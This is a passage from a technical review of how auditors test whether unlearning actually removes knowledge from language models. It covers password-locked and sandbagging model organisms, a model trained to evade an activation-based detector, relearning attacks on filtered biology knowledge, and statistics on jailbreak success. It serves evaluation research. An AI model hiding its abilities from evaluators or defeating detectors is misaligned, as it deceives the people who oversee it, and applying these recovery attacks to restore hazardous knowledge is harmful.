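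Few studies state in advance how small an effect they could detect. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, is an exception. It calculates that 600 paired observations would detect a 30% relative reduction in its main measure more than 95% of the time, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between paired results. That is the power to detect an effect of unlearning, whereas an auditor needs the power to detect knowledge that remains afterward.

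Choosing subjects by how well models know them is another easy way to get controls. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, used questions about Harry Potter as known material and questions about TOFU's invented authors as material a model cannot know. They measured whether a model's activations shift in a consistent direction when a question names the subject instead of an anonymous stand-in. All nine measures separated the two kinds of material across ten models. But Harry Potter is among the subjects language models know best, so the controls are at opposite extremes. Peleg and colleagues say they still need to test intermediate levels of knowledge, the levels that matter to an auditor of unlearned models.

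### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the first widely used positive controls for hidden abilities. They wanted to know when fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model has but does not show, and they knew of only a few natural examples. So they trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one otherwise. Anyone with the password can measure the model's full ability, and therefore the elicitation gap.

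The attackers did not have the password. On tasks that need long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, recovery took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a whole program. An auditor who measured her attack's power on a programming control could therefore overestimate its power on a multiple-choice test such as WMDP. When the demonstrations came from a weak model, performance stayed below the full level however many demonstrations the attackers used.

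Later work has shown that an attack on a model with hidden abilities can fail because that version of the attack is weak. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a 2025 comparison, *The Elicitation Game*, found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, could not. The 2026 researchers used a different steering operation at selected places in the network and matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. An auditor using only the earlier steering method would have recorded failures on models that still had the abilities. The new method also helps detect deliberate underperformance on datasets other than the one the researchers used to set it up, but it did not generalize from one way of hiding an ability to another. Fine-tuning remains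 the usual standard of comparison, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted approach.

In these studies, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage. Sandbagging means deliberately concealing an ability during a test. One team produced five models, some of them password-locked and the rest harmless decoys with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. Two rules ensured that each model was correctly labelled. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant. A decoy could score no more than five points below the model it came from.

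A second team then tried to identify the sandbaggers. In 160 person-hours without training the models, it classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three decoys as sandbaggers. In another 80 person-hours, with training allowed, it classified two correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task brought out the full ability of every sandbagger, but it also raised the scores of some decoys, so a higher score after fine-tuning did not show that a model had been hiding ability. Training on other tasks did not bring out the sandbaggers' full ability, although Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one set of problems could bring out hidden ability on others.

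One-shot fine-tuning succeeded on both sandbaggers in the final game, which puts a lower bound of only 22% on its power. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models, including those from an earlier trial game, and one team of testers cannot support statistical guarantees.

### The Concealed Information Test

Police investigators use the Concealed Information Test to find out whether a suspect knows details of a crime. They show the suspect the true detail among plausible decoys and look for a stronger physical response to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the idea to multiple-choice questions, using a model's activations rather than its answer to identify which option it recognises as correct.

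He first takes questions that the model answers correctly when nothing gives it a reason to hide the answer. For each question, he records the activations at the last token of every option and subtracts the average for the wrong options from those for the right one. The average of these differences over all the questions gives a direction w. For a new question, each option j gets the score

r_j = x_j · w

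where x_j is the option's activations and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The option with the highest score is the one that the model recognises. Dingeto compares the share of right answers recognised in this way with a baseline, the share on questions that the model does not know, which is usually about 0.30 to 0.35 on a test with four options.

The readout scored high on positive controls that other researchers had built, with recognition of 0.93 on a password-locked model and 0.90 on a model trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests. But when Dingeto applied RMU to Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, recognition on the forgotten questions fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the baseline of 0.35. In a separate analysis, recognition after RMU was again at the baseline, while a positive control scored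 0.751, so the readout was still working. Dingeto concludes that it can distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't.

The RMU result is ambiguous because the readout depends on the activations that RMU scrambles, so it could fall to the baseline even if the weights still held the knowledge. One RMU version of Zephyr regained its lost score after training on five unrelated examples. On the RMU version that Dingeto tested, the readout fell from 0.91 to 0.46. If that version also retained the knowledge, the readout missed most of it. Peleg and colleagues also found that RMU changed the internal pattern associated with a known subject more than methods that act mainly on outputs did, but RMU did not erase the pattern.

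Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and he accepts that light fine-tuning may restore some of it. In the terms used for unlearning claims, this definition covers deep suppression as well as removal. He also notes that the readout cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. The confidence intervals for RMU (0.30 to 0.49) and the baseline (0.28 to 0.41) overlap, so some recognition may remain.

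The readout also fails against a model trained to defeat it. Dingeto trained a model to perform normally when the prompt contained a trigger, and to underperform and suppress the recognition signal when it didn't. The model still scored 71% with the trigger, but recognition without the trigger fell to 0.34, near the baseline of 0.31. An auditor who had measured the readout's power only on the password-locked model would have expected it to work on this one too.

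### Planted facts

Invented facts make good controls because they appear in a model's training data only if someone puts them there. Before training, an auditor can give the developer a set of invented facts and ask the developer to include a random half in the training data. The developer then unlearns that half along with the real target, and the auditor attacks the model without knowing which half was included. The facts left out are the negative controls. If the attack recovers the included facts, the unlearning failed on them.

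Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, trained language models with 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters to classify comments, for example by whether the writer was young or old. They gave some of the comments the wrong label. A model that has never seen a mislabelled comment will usually expect the right label, so expecting the wrong one is strong evidence that the comment was in its training data. They trained the models on half of the mislabelled comments and then unlearned them, and never showed the models the other half.

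The audit's result depended heavily on the choice of texts. With ordinary texts, it identified 21% of the texts in the model's training data before unlearning, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 1.6% afterwards. With the planted texts, it still identified 17% after unlearning by the same method on the same model. The model before unlearning is a positive control. Because the ordinary audit identified only 21% of the texts there, it would have missed most of them even if the unlearning had done nothing, so the drop to 1.6% is weaker evidence of successful unlearning than it appears.

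### Whether built controls are too easy

Auditors build most of these controls themselves, and knowledge may be easier to recover from a model built to hide it than from one in which unlearning happened to leave some behind. The attack's measured power would then be too high. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that if knowledge is easy to extract from a control, success against it shows that the control is weak and is little evidence that the method is strong. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit knowledge from than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

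Planted facts have a similar problem. Du and colleagues chose mislabelled texts because these are the easiest to detect, so their audit probably detects them more reliably than it would detect ordinary training data. This does not weaken their finding that planted texts survived unlearning, but it would weaken a claim of successful removal if such an audit had found nothing. Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning seems to remove freshly taught facts more easily than old ones, so the disappearance of a planted fact is weak evidence that the real target has gone too.

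Knowledge in built controls can also be harder to find than knowledge that unlearning really leaves behind. Yang and Yeung's output suppression passed all the query-only tests in 12 cells, and ordinary unlearning is unlikely to lower exactly the right scores by the right amount. Taylor and colleagues note that training a model directly to conceal an ability may produce a harder case than one that arises by accident. The objection is therefore strongest when the same auditor builds simple controls and designs the attack, and weaker when a separate team builds controls to defeat that attack.

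Another option is to use models in which a strong attack has already found knowledge left after real unlearning. Che and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model unlearned with Representation Rerouting, which regained most of its score under tampering but almost none under prompt attacks. That model can serve as an unplanned positive control for prompt attacks, which detected little of the knowledge it retained.

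These natural controls include only models whose knowledge some attack has already recovered, so an auditor can't use them to test how her attacks would do against a model whose knowledge no attack has yet recovered. For that, she needs a control built by someone who deliberately hides knowledge in a model.

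## How much attacker effort a failed relearning run covers

Whether an attack finds retained knowledge also depends on how long the attacker continues. In a relearning attack, the attacker trains the unlearned model further and tests it at intervals on the supposedly removed knowledge, which gives a curve of score against effort. Suppose an auditor counts a score of 50% as recovery and stops after 500 training steps with the score at 33%. She has learned only that this run would need more than 500 steps to recover the knowledge, and it might need 600 or 6 million.

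When a relearning run hits its step limit before recovery, statisticians call the result censored. The same happens when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, because the doctors know only that those patients outlived the trial. Suppose an auditor makes five runs with a limit of 1,000 steps. One recovers the knowledge at 300 steps, one at 700, and three hit the limit. If she enters 1,000 for those three, she gets an average of 800, which understates the true average by an unknown amount. She can still say that the median number of steps to recovery is above 1,000 and that the fastest run took 300, which is the figure an attacker cares about.

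Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the rise in score during the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that this number is hard to interpret when methods start from different scores. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, report an extreme case for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and WMDP's computer-security questions. One method they tested, selective pruning, deletes parts of the network that respond more to the forgotten texts than to other texts. When they trained the pruned model further on texts that the unlearning was meant to leave alone, its accuracy went from 51.5% to 51.3%. Their reference, apparently the untreated model, went from 58.3% to 58.1%. Judged by the rise alone, both resisted relearning perfectly, but pruning had removed so little that there was hardly anything to recover. To make comparisons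 fairer, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* saves the model after every pass of unlearning, attacks each saved version, and compares only versions with nearly the same accuracy before the attack.

### A failed run of 10,000 steps

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with more training steps on more examples than any earlier study in their comparison. The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a mix with a higher share of scientific and instructional text. To build the filter, they had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents that Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning biology. The strict filter dropped every document containing two or more of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of the final mix. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation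 used for training, and the models' scores on general tests did not fall noticeably.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on two passes through the same 24,453 documents. In two of the four runs they adjusted all the weights, and in the other two they trained only a small add-on (a method called LoRA). For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected with circuit-breaking. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the circuit-breaking models.

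Training on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia text unrelated to the tested biology, did not change the filtered models' scores. It quickly undid circuit-breaking, though, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge.

The size of this attack looks different in each unit.

| Unit | Size of the attack | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | up to 10,000 | how much text each step uses (here about 30,000 tokens) |
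| Tokens | 305 million | repetition: only half of this text is distinct |
| Documents | 24,453 | how closely they match the target |
| Computation | about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors | trial runs made to find good settings |
| Money | about $100 for computation, if an H200 rents for $3 an hour | the price of collecting the documents |

An attacker's skill has no unit, but it affects all the others, because someone who knows which settings work needs fewer steps.

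Data may cost an attacker far more than computation does. According to O'Brien and colleagues, making the WMDP collections and questions cost over $200,000, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training text. They admit that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They are unsure how much effort it would take to assemble a truly dangerous collection, or how well training on it would work.

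For some purposes the attacker can skip the training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Circuit-breaking prevented this, but no defence held when the model was fine-tuned first and then given the summary. These results don't contradict the claim that the knowledge is absent, because the models had the text in front of them. But a measure of attacker effort in training steps doesn't cover an attacker who already has the paper.

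### The cost of teaching a model that never knew

With enough text and computation, anyone can teach a model almost any subject, including a model that never met it before. A developer therefore can't sensibly claim that further training will never bring the knowledge back. She can claim that bringing it back costs as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. Let C(s) be the least effort at which a model reaches the score s. The cost ratio is

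R = C(s) for the unlearned model / C(s) for the reference model

A ratio near zero means the knowledge was still in the weights and the training only uncovered it. If the ratio is near 1, the model's earlier knowledge did not reduce the effort the attacker needed. Like Deeb and Roger's held-out facts, the ratio separates recovery from teaching, but it does so by comparing effort.

To measure it, the auditor fixes the score s in advance and trains both models on the same texts. She tunes the settings separately for each model, because a learning rate that suits one may ruin the other, and she tests often enough to see when each model's score crosses s. Either run may reach its limit, say 10,000 steps for both, before that happens.

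| Unlearned model reaches s | Reference model reaches s | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| after 200 steps | after 8,000 steps | R = 0.025 |
| after 200 steps | not within 10,000 steps | R is below 0.02 |
| not within 10,000 steps | after 8,000 steps | R is above 1.25 |
| not within 10,000 steps | not within 10,000 steps | nothing about R |

The last row, where neither model learns, matters most for interpreting failed attacks. In that case the attack was too weak to teach the subject, so an auditor who wants evidence of removal should increase the effort until the reference model learns.

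The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues can serve as the reference. They resisted more than ten times as long as the circuit-broken models, so the ratio for circuit-breaking is below about 0.1. But an unlearned model that also withstood 10,000 steps would fall into the last row. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the 550 billion the models originally trained on. Assuming documents of average length, the strict filter removed some 47 billion tokens, about 150 times as many as the attack used. Much of that text was harmless, and the attack's documents were unusually relevant, so the attack was stronger than these proportions suggest. Still, the run gives no direct evidence about an attack ten times as large.

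A ratio above 1 needs careful interpretation because unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it learns everything slowly, or the developer may have trained it to resist fine-tuning while leaving the knowledge in place. The auditor can check for general damage by teaching both models an unrelated subject and comparing how much training each needs.

The reference also shows how much of a curve's rise comes from something other than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite their biology documents to contain false information, hoping that training on them would make a model harder to teach. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. They suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess.

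### Fast and slow returns

Some edited knowledge returns within three training steps. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a tiny network of about 810,000 parameters to recite a planted sentence, edited different parts of it until it stopped, and then trained it on the sentence again. They counted recovery when the network gave the secret a probability above 90%. Recovery took one step after an edit to one set of attention weights, and two or three steps after the other edits.

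Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. They are probably right, since a classifier given the network's activations could still identify the memorized text perfectly after the edit. The step counts are weaker evidence. Rupa and Andy list two steps for the unedited network, which could already recite the sentence, so a difference of one or two steps means little. They list no count for a network that had never stored the sentence, and a network that small might learn one short secret in a few steps anyway.

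The edited network stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps of training on background text that left out the secret. A control network with random weights stayed below 1.6%. This failed run covers 50 steps on one kind of text, and the same edited network produced the secret after very few steps when the training text contained it.

Some other methods take longer to undo. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) relearned with up to 50 examples and a limit of 1,000 steps. Their model took 820 steps to regain 90% of the original performance, while one treated with NPO, an older method, took 290 with the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size. Their method is therefore almost three times as slow to undo, but the comparison doesn't show how close it comes to removing the knowledge. It would be close if a model that never knew the material needed 900 steps to reach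 the same performance, but both methods would be far from removal if such a model needed 20,000.

The 820-step figure also applies only to an attacker who chooses to train. Zhang and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and add a few thousand adjustable gates that weaken selected internal signals. An attacker who received the gates as separate numbers could set them to zero and restore the original model without training. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, jailbreak prompts, which don't require access to the weights, recovered 38.4%.

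*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reply "No idea" to questions about the forgotten facts while keeping its other answers close to the original's. Further training on unrelated topics, or on the texts used to protect other abilities, brought back little of the forgotten material. Training on part of that material also brought back little of the rest. The original model had learned these facts in its initial training, so producing a reference model without them would take a lot of compute. Without such a model, there is no baseline for judging how small the recovery was.

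Their scoring is stricter than usual, which makes the result more persuasive. They ask each question in up to 15 wordings, with and without other answered questions as examples, and count a fact as forgotten only if every attempt fails. For some unlearned models, this raised measured accuracy on the facts meant to be forgotten by up to 43% over a single wording. An auditor who tests only one wording after each round of training will therefore tend to see accuracy cross her threshold too late.

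### Paying for resistance in advance

Developers can also use their own computation to increase the amount that relearning takes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of filtering at this stage, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without filtering. They then divided the computation used for each filtered model by the computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical articles equally well. For the largest models, this slowdown was about 30 when they dropped whole documents and over 7,000 when they hid individual medical tokens. Short passages inside otherwise harmless documents can teach a model a good deal. For example, researchers found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned basic French from scraps of it in English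 texts.

The slowdown measures how little medicine a filtered model learned for the computation used to train it, not how much effort an attacker would need to teach it. But it does show that filtered models differ in how much they learn. One trained with document filtering still learned as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. If an auditor used the filtered model as her reference, it would be quicker to teach than a model starting with no medical knowledge, so R would come out too high and the unlearned model would look better than it is. The slowdown also grew with model size, so an auditor can't simply apply a figure from small models to large ones.

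The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. Rathi and Radford say their models span two orders of magnitude in computation, so a factor of 7,000 seems to require extrapolating the unfiltered curve below its smallest model. They also report that filtering withstood adversarial fine-tuning ten times better than a leading unlearning method.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts instead from a model that has already undergone unlearning and trains a new, randomly initialized model to imitate it. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so knowledge that the old one merely suppresses should mostly not transfer. This made relearning much harder, but it requires training from scratch. UNDO, a version that needs less computation, mixes random noise into the unlearned model's weights and then trains the noised model to imitate the unlearned model without noise.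 More noise gave flatter relearning curves but required proportionally more computation to restore the other abilities. A noise setting of 0.2 helped noticeably when the target was a language, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, this work used models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps.

Adding noise to the weights or starting from fresh ones appears to matter. Rupa and Andy trained a network that had memorized secrets to imitate one that never had, without resetting its weights first. The trained network stopped giving the secrets, but a classifier could still recognise memorized text from its activations 92% of the time, compared with at most 66% for the network it imitated.

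### Which efforts to try

An attacker can use a budget of 10,000 steps in different ways. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues varied only the training text. They attacked unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters by training each one on texts it was supposed to keep, on the forgotten texts, or on a mixture. The table shows how much of the forgotten TOFU answers a model can reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three sizes of forgotten set. The reference model was never trained on the forgotten authors.

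| Model | Before attack | Kept texts | Forgotten texts | Mixture | Average of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 | 0.339 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 | 0.350 |
| Selective pruning | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.431 | 0.443 | 0.391 |

The reference model learned little from any attack, so the large score increases in the other models come mostly from knowledge they had kept. This comparison measures scores after equal effort, whereas R compares the effort needed to reach the same score. The comparison can therefore show that R is below 1, but not by how much.

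RMU has a better average than gradient ascent and selective pruning, but it is the worst model in the table under the mixture. An auditor who had tried only the kept texts or only the forgotten texts would have reported a score below 0.14. An attacker keeps the model from whichever run worked best, so the best run is the right measure of risk, not the average. O'Brien and colleagues plot the mean and standard deviation of their four runs, which is good practice for describing an attack's typical effect, but a reader who wants to know what an attacker could achieve needs the highest curve. The auditor should also take the best of the same number of runs on the reference model.

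Chen, Hsieh and colleagues explain why the attacker's choice of text matters. A network layer multiplies each incoming signal x_j by a weight W_ij, and the size of a training update to W_ij is proportional to x_j. If a signal is zero on all the attacker's texts, training leaves the weights attached to it unchanged. An edit to weights whose signals are nonzero only on the forgotten material can therefore survive any amount of training on other material, but training that includes some of the forgotten texts can undo it.

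Learning rate, batch size, random seed, and the choice between adjusting all weights and training an add-on can also matter. If the auditor draws combinations of these settings at random from those an attacker might plausibly use, the zero-failure bound applies to the share of combinations that would succeed. Four failed runs, the number O'Brien and colleagues made, are compatible with up to 53% of such combinations succeeding. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failed runs. Runs that share a learning rate and documents provide less evidence than independent runs, as similar prompts do. For the same total computation, an auditor can often learn more by starting many varied runs, stopping the unpromising ones early and extending the rest, though a run stopped early is censored at that point.

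An evaluator should count the steps an attacker spends searching for settings that work. If an attacker tries 20 combinations of settings for 500 steps each and the last one works, the attack took 10,000 steps, not 500. But once the attacker publishes the successful settings, others need only 500 steps, so the lower figure is the lasting measure of effort for a model with public weights.

Attacker skill is harder to sample. A practical approach is to give several independent teams the same model and budget, then count teams instead of runs, just as one counts families of prompts instead of single prompts. If three teams are a random sample of similar teams and all three fail, up to 63% of similar teams could still succeed, at 95% confidence.

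### Budgets stated in money

A statement that recovery costs more than $1,000 is easy to understand but goes out of date quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computation halves every two years. A training run that cost $1,000 in 2026 would cost $250 in 2030 and about $30 in 2036, with no change in the model or the attack. An attacker with $1,000 in 2036 could afford 32 times as much training as the auditor tried.

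Data can also get cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues had a commercial language model write their 1,000 questions and two altered versions of the whole document collection, which would have taken people a long time. If an attacker could get a capable model to write accurate training text on a dangerous subject, the cost of data, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the main obstacle, would fall.

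The estimate will go out of date more slowly if the auditor reports the effort in physical units, such as tokens, steps and processor-hours on named hardware. The auditor should also give the date of the dollar figure and the prices used, so that later readers can redo the conversion. The physical measurements also go out of date, because a better training method may reach the same score in fewer steps, and only a new attack on the same model can show that. A company that keeps its weights private can repeat the audit and withdraw the model if the cost of recovery has fallen too far, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

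## Predicting success at budgets larger than those tested

An attacker may have a much larger budget than the auditor who tested the model. The auditor can run tests at the larger budget herself, or she can fit a curve to her results and extend it to the attacker's budget. Extending the curve takes far fewer resources, but it works only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the budgets she tested.

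### Why success grows more slowly than the average suggests

The formula for the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^N, uses the same success rate p for every attempt. But some answers are much easier to recover than others. The table shows how many answers an attacker recovers at least once in three hypothetical sets of 100 questions, each set averaging a 1% success rate per attempt.

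| Success rates per attempt | 10 attempts each | 100 attempts each | 1,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Ten questions at 10%, the rest at 0 | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One question at 100%, the rest at 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Early attempts solve the easy questions, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) derives this effect from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, and warns that using the average success rate in the formula can overstate success over repeated attempts.

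### The Beta model

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that uses a Beta distribution to model how success rates vary across questions. Kaur uses the same distribution for families of attempts. Each question has its own success rate θ between 0 and 1, and the density of θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) · (1 − θ)^(b−1). The smaller a is, the more questions have success rates close to zero.

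For a question with rate θ, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

share of questions never recovered = Γ(a + b) · Γ(b + N) / (Γ(b) · Γ(a + b + N))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large N this is close to C/N^a, with C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), so

success at N ≈ 1 − C/N^a

The power of N appears because the questions still unrecovered after N attempts are mostly those with rates below about 1/N, and their share of a Beta distribution shrinks like 1/N^a. A larger a therefore means faster growth. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but its formulas agree with this.)

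To fit the model, Feng, Liu and colleagues count the successes in n attempts on each question and find the a and b that make those counts most probable. They can then remove C by dividing the formula at N by the formula at n. If S is the measured success at n, the anchored form is

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − S) · (n/N)^a

Suppose an auditor recovers 10% of the questions within 100 attempts each and estimates a = 0.2. At 10,000 attempts each, n/N is 0.01 and 0.01^0.2 is about 0.40, so the predicted share of questions recovered is 1 − 0.9 × 0.40, or about 64%. If all the questions were equally hard, the predicted share would be 99.997%.

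The 64% relies on the large-N approximation, which is accurate only when the smaller budget is large compared with b. A Beta distribution with a = 0.2 that gives exactly 10% at 100 attempts has b of about 145, and the exact formula then predicts 57% instead. Feng, Liu and colleagues correct for this by replacing N with N + b + (a − 1)/2.

### How well it predicted jailbreaks

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They used 159 harmful requests and all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then used a sample of 100 to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

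The abstract and main table give an average error of 1.66 percentage points, which matches the mean of the table's twelve errors. The introduction gives 1.25, and the discussion of another figure gives 1.8. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed rate into the campaign formula, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed.

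This was a fairly easy test for a method that a removal claim might depend on. The true success rate at 1,000 attempts was at least 72% in every combination and above 97% in half of them, so the predictions had little room to be wrong. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, the worst by six percentage points. The Beta distribution passed a check of fit in nine combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two, where too many requests had rates near 0 or 1. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of several Beta distributions, which could describe such data better.

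The fitted a is also specific to one combination of attack, model and judge. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly misspelling the request succeeded less often on a single try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. Misspelling had overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts it succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

The attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one of their jailbreak attacks had sent the same prompt a hundred times to a model set to give its most probable reply, so the hundred attempts amounted to one. They turned on random sampling and repeated all the experiments. They recommend reporting the number of distinct replies per request divided by the number of attempts.

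### When every attempt has failed

The method fails when no attempt succeeds, which is the result that a removal claim normally rests on. The best-fitting Beta distribution then gives every question a success rate of zero, so the fitted model predicts no success at any budget. The data also can't determine the parameter a, because any value of a fits almost perfectly if b is large enough.

Suppose an auditor makes 100 attempts on each of 159 questions and all fail. The table shows how many questions an attacker could recover with 10,000 attempts each, under Beta distributions that would produce the auditor's result 5% of the time.

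| Spread of success rates | Questions recovered within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| a = 0.15, the lowest value in the jailbreak tests | 33% |
| a = 1 | 66% |
| All questions equally hard | 85% |

The last row applies the campaign bound to all 15,900 attempts. By Jensen's inequality, this is the highest value that any spread of rates allows at this confidence level. An auditor with no successes can therefore use it without assuming a Beta distribution, if her questions are a random sample and her attempts are independent.

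A Beta distribution also implies that enough attempts will eventually succeed on every question, because it never sets a success rate at exactly zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues describe a version in which a share π of the questions is unbreakable, so that success levels off at 1 − π. For an unlearned model, π is close to what the auditor wants to know. But a hundred failures on a question are almost equally likely whether its success rate is zero or one in a million, so she can't estimate π without assuming something about the shape of the distribution near zero.

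### A check on unlearned models

The leak@k measurements of Reisizadeh and colleagues can be used to test extrapolation on unlearned models. Their curve, 1 − (1 − L₁)k^(−γ), is the anchored form with n = 1 and γ in place of a. They fitted it only to budgets they had measured, from 1 to 128 replies per question. The predictions below for TOFU come from refitting the curve by their method to the results for up to 8 replies and extending it to 128.

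| Model | Leakage at 1 reply | At 8 replies | Predicted at 128 | Measured at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 57% | 62% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 69% | 75% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 35% | 60% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 4.7% | 9% | 15% |
| RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 4.1% |

The prediction was too low for all nine models listed. Its relative error was largest for RULE, the method that leaked least, where an auditor would most want to rely on the prediction. The predictions were too low partly because eight replies are too few for the large-N approximation. For LoUK, a full Beta distribution that matches the leakage at 1 and 8 replies predicts 49% at 128, which is better but still well below 60%.

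The growth in leakage also depends on how the model samples its replies. A common setting, top-p, limits each draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage on TOFU stayed almost constant as the number of replies grew when p was 0.2, but rose steeply when p was 1. An auditor who samples only at the low setting would predict almost no growth, and could underestimate what an attacker who can raise p would extract.

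They also tested Zephyr after unlearning with NPO. It answered the open-ended WMDP questions with gibberish, and the judge found no leaks. A fit to those scores would predict zero leakage at any number of replies, whether or not the model still had the knowledge.

### Using probabilities instead of successes

An auditor learns more from a failed attempt if she can see how close it came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a prompt elicits a given output, which is above zero even when no sampled reply contains the answer.

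They then predict the highest probability that an attacker will find among many prompts. They convert each prompt's probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. A straight line in these units means that −log p for the best of n prompts shrinks as a power of n.

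Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 gives the answer a probability of at least 10^−8, and the best gives it 10^−6. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the size of the exponent by three quarters, from 8 to 6. Extending the line applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase in prompts. This predicts 10^−4.5 for the best of 10,000 prompts and 10^−3.4, or about one reply in 2,400, for the best of 100,000. The auditor can therefore forecast results for a budget a hundred times her own, even though none of her attempts succeeded.

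In their main test, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits the whole distribution of scores instead of its tail, were too low 72% of the time.

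The forecast assumes that the attacker draws prompts from the same distribution as the auditor. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model, and they did not test this. Most of their experiments also track one exact wording, but a model could give the same information in other words.

For unlearning, the auditor would also have to make the same forecast for a reference model and compare the two. The jailbreak researchers did not need this step because the models they tested certainly had the knowledge.

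Several papers from 2026 develop the approach:

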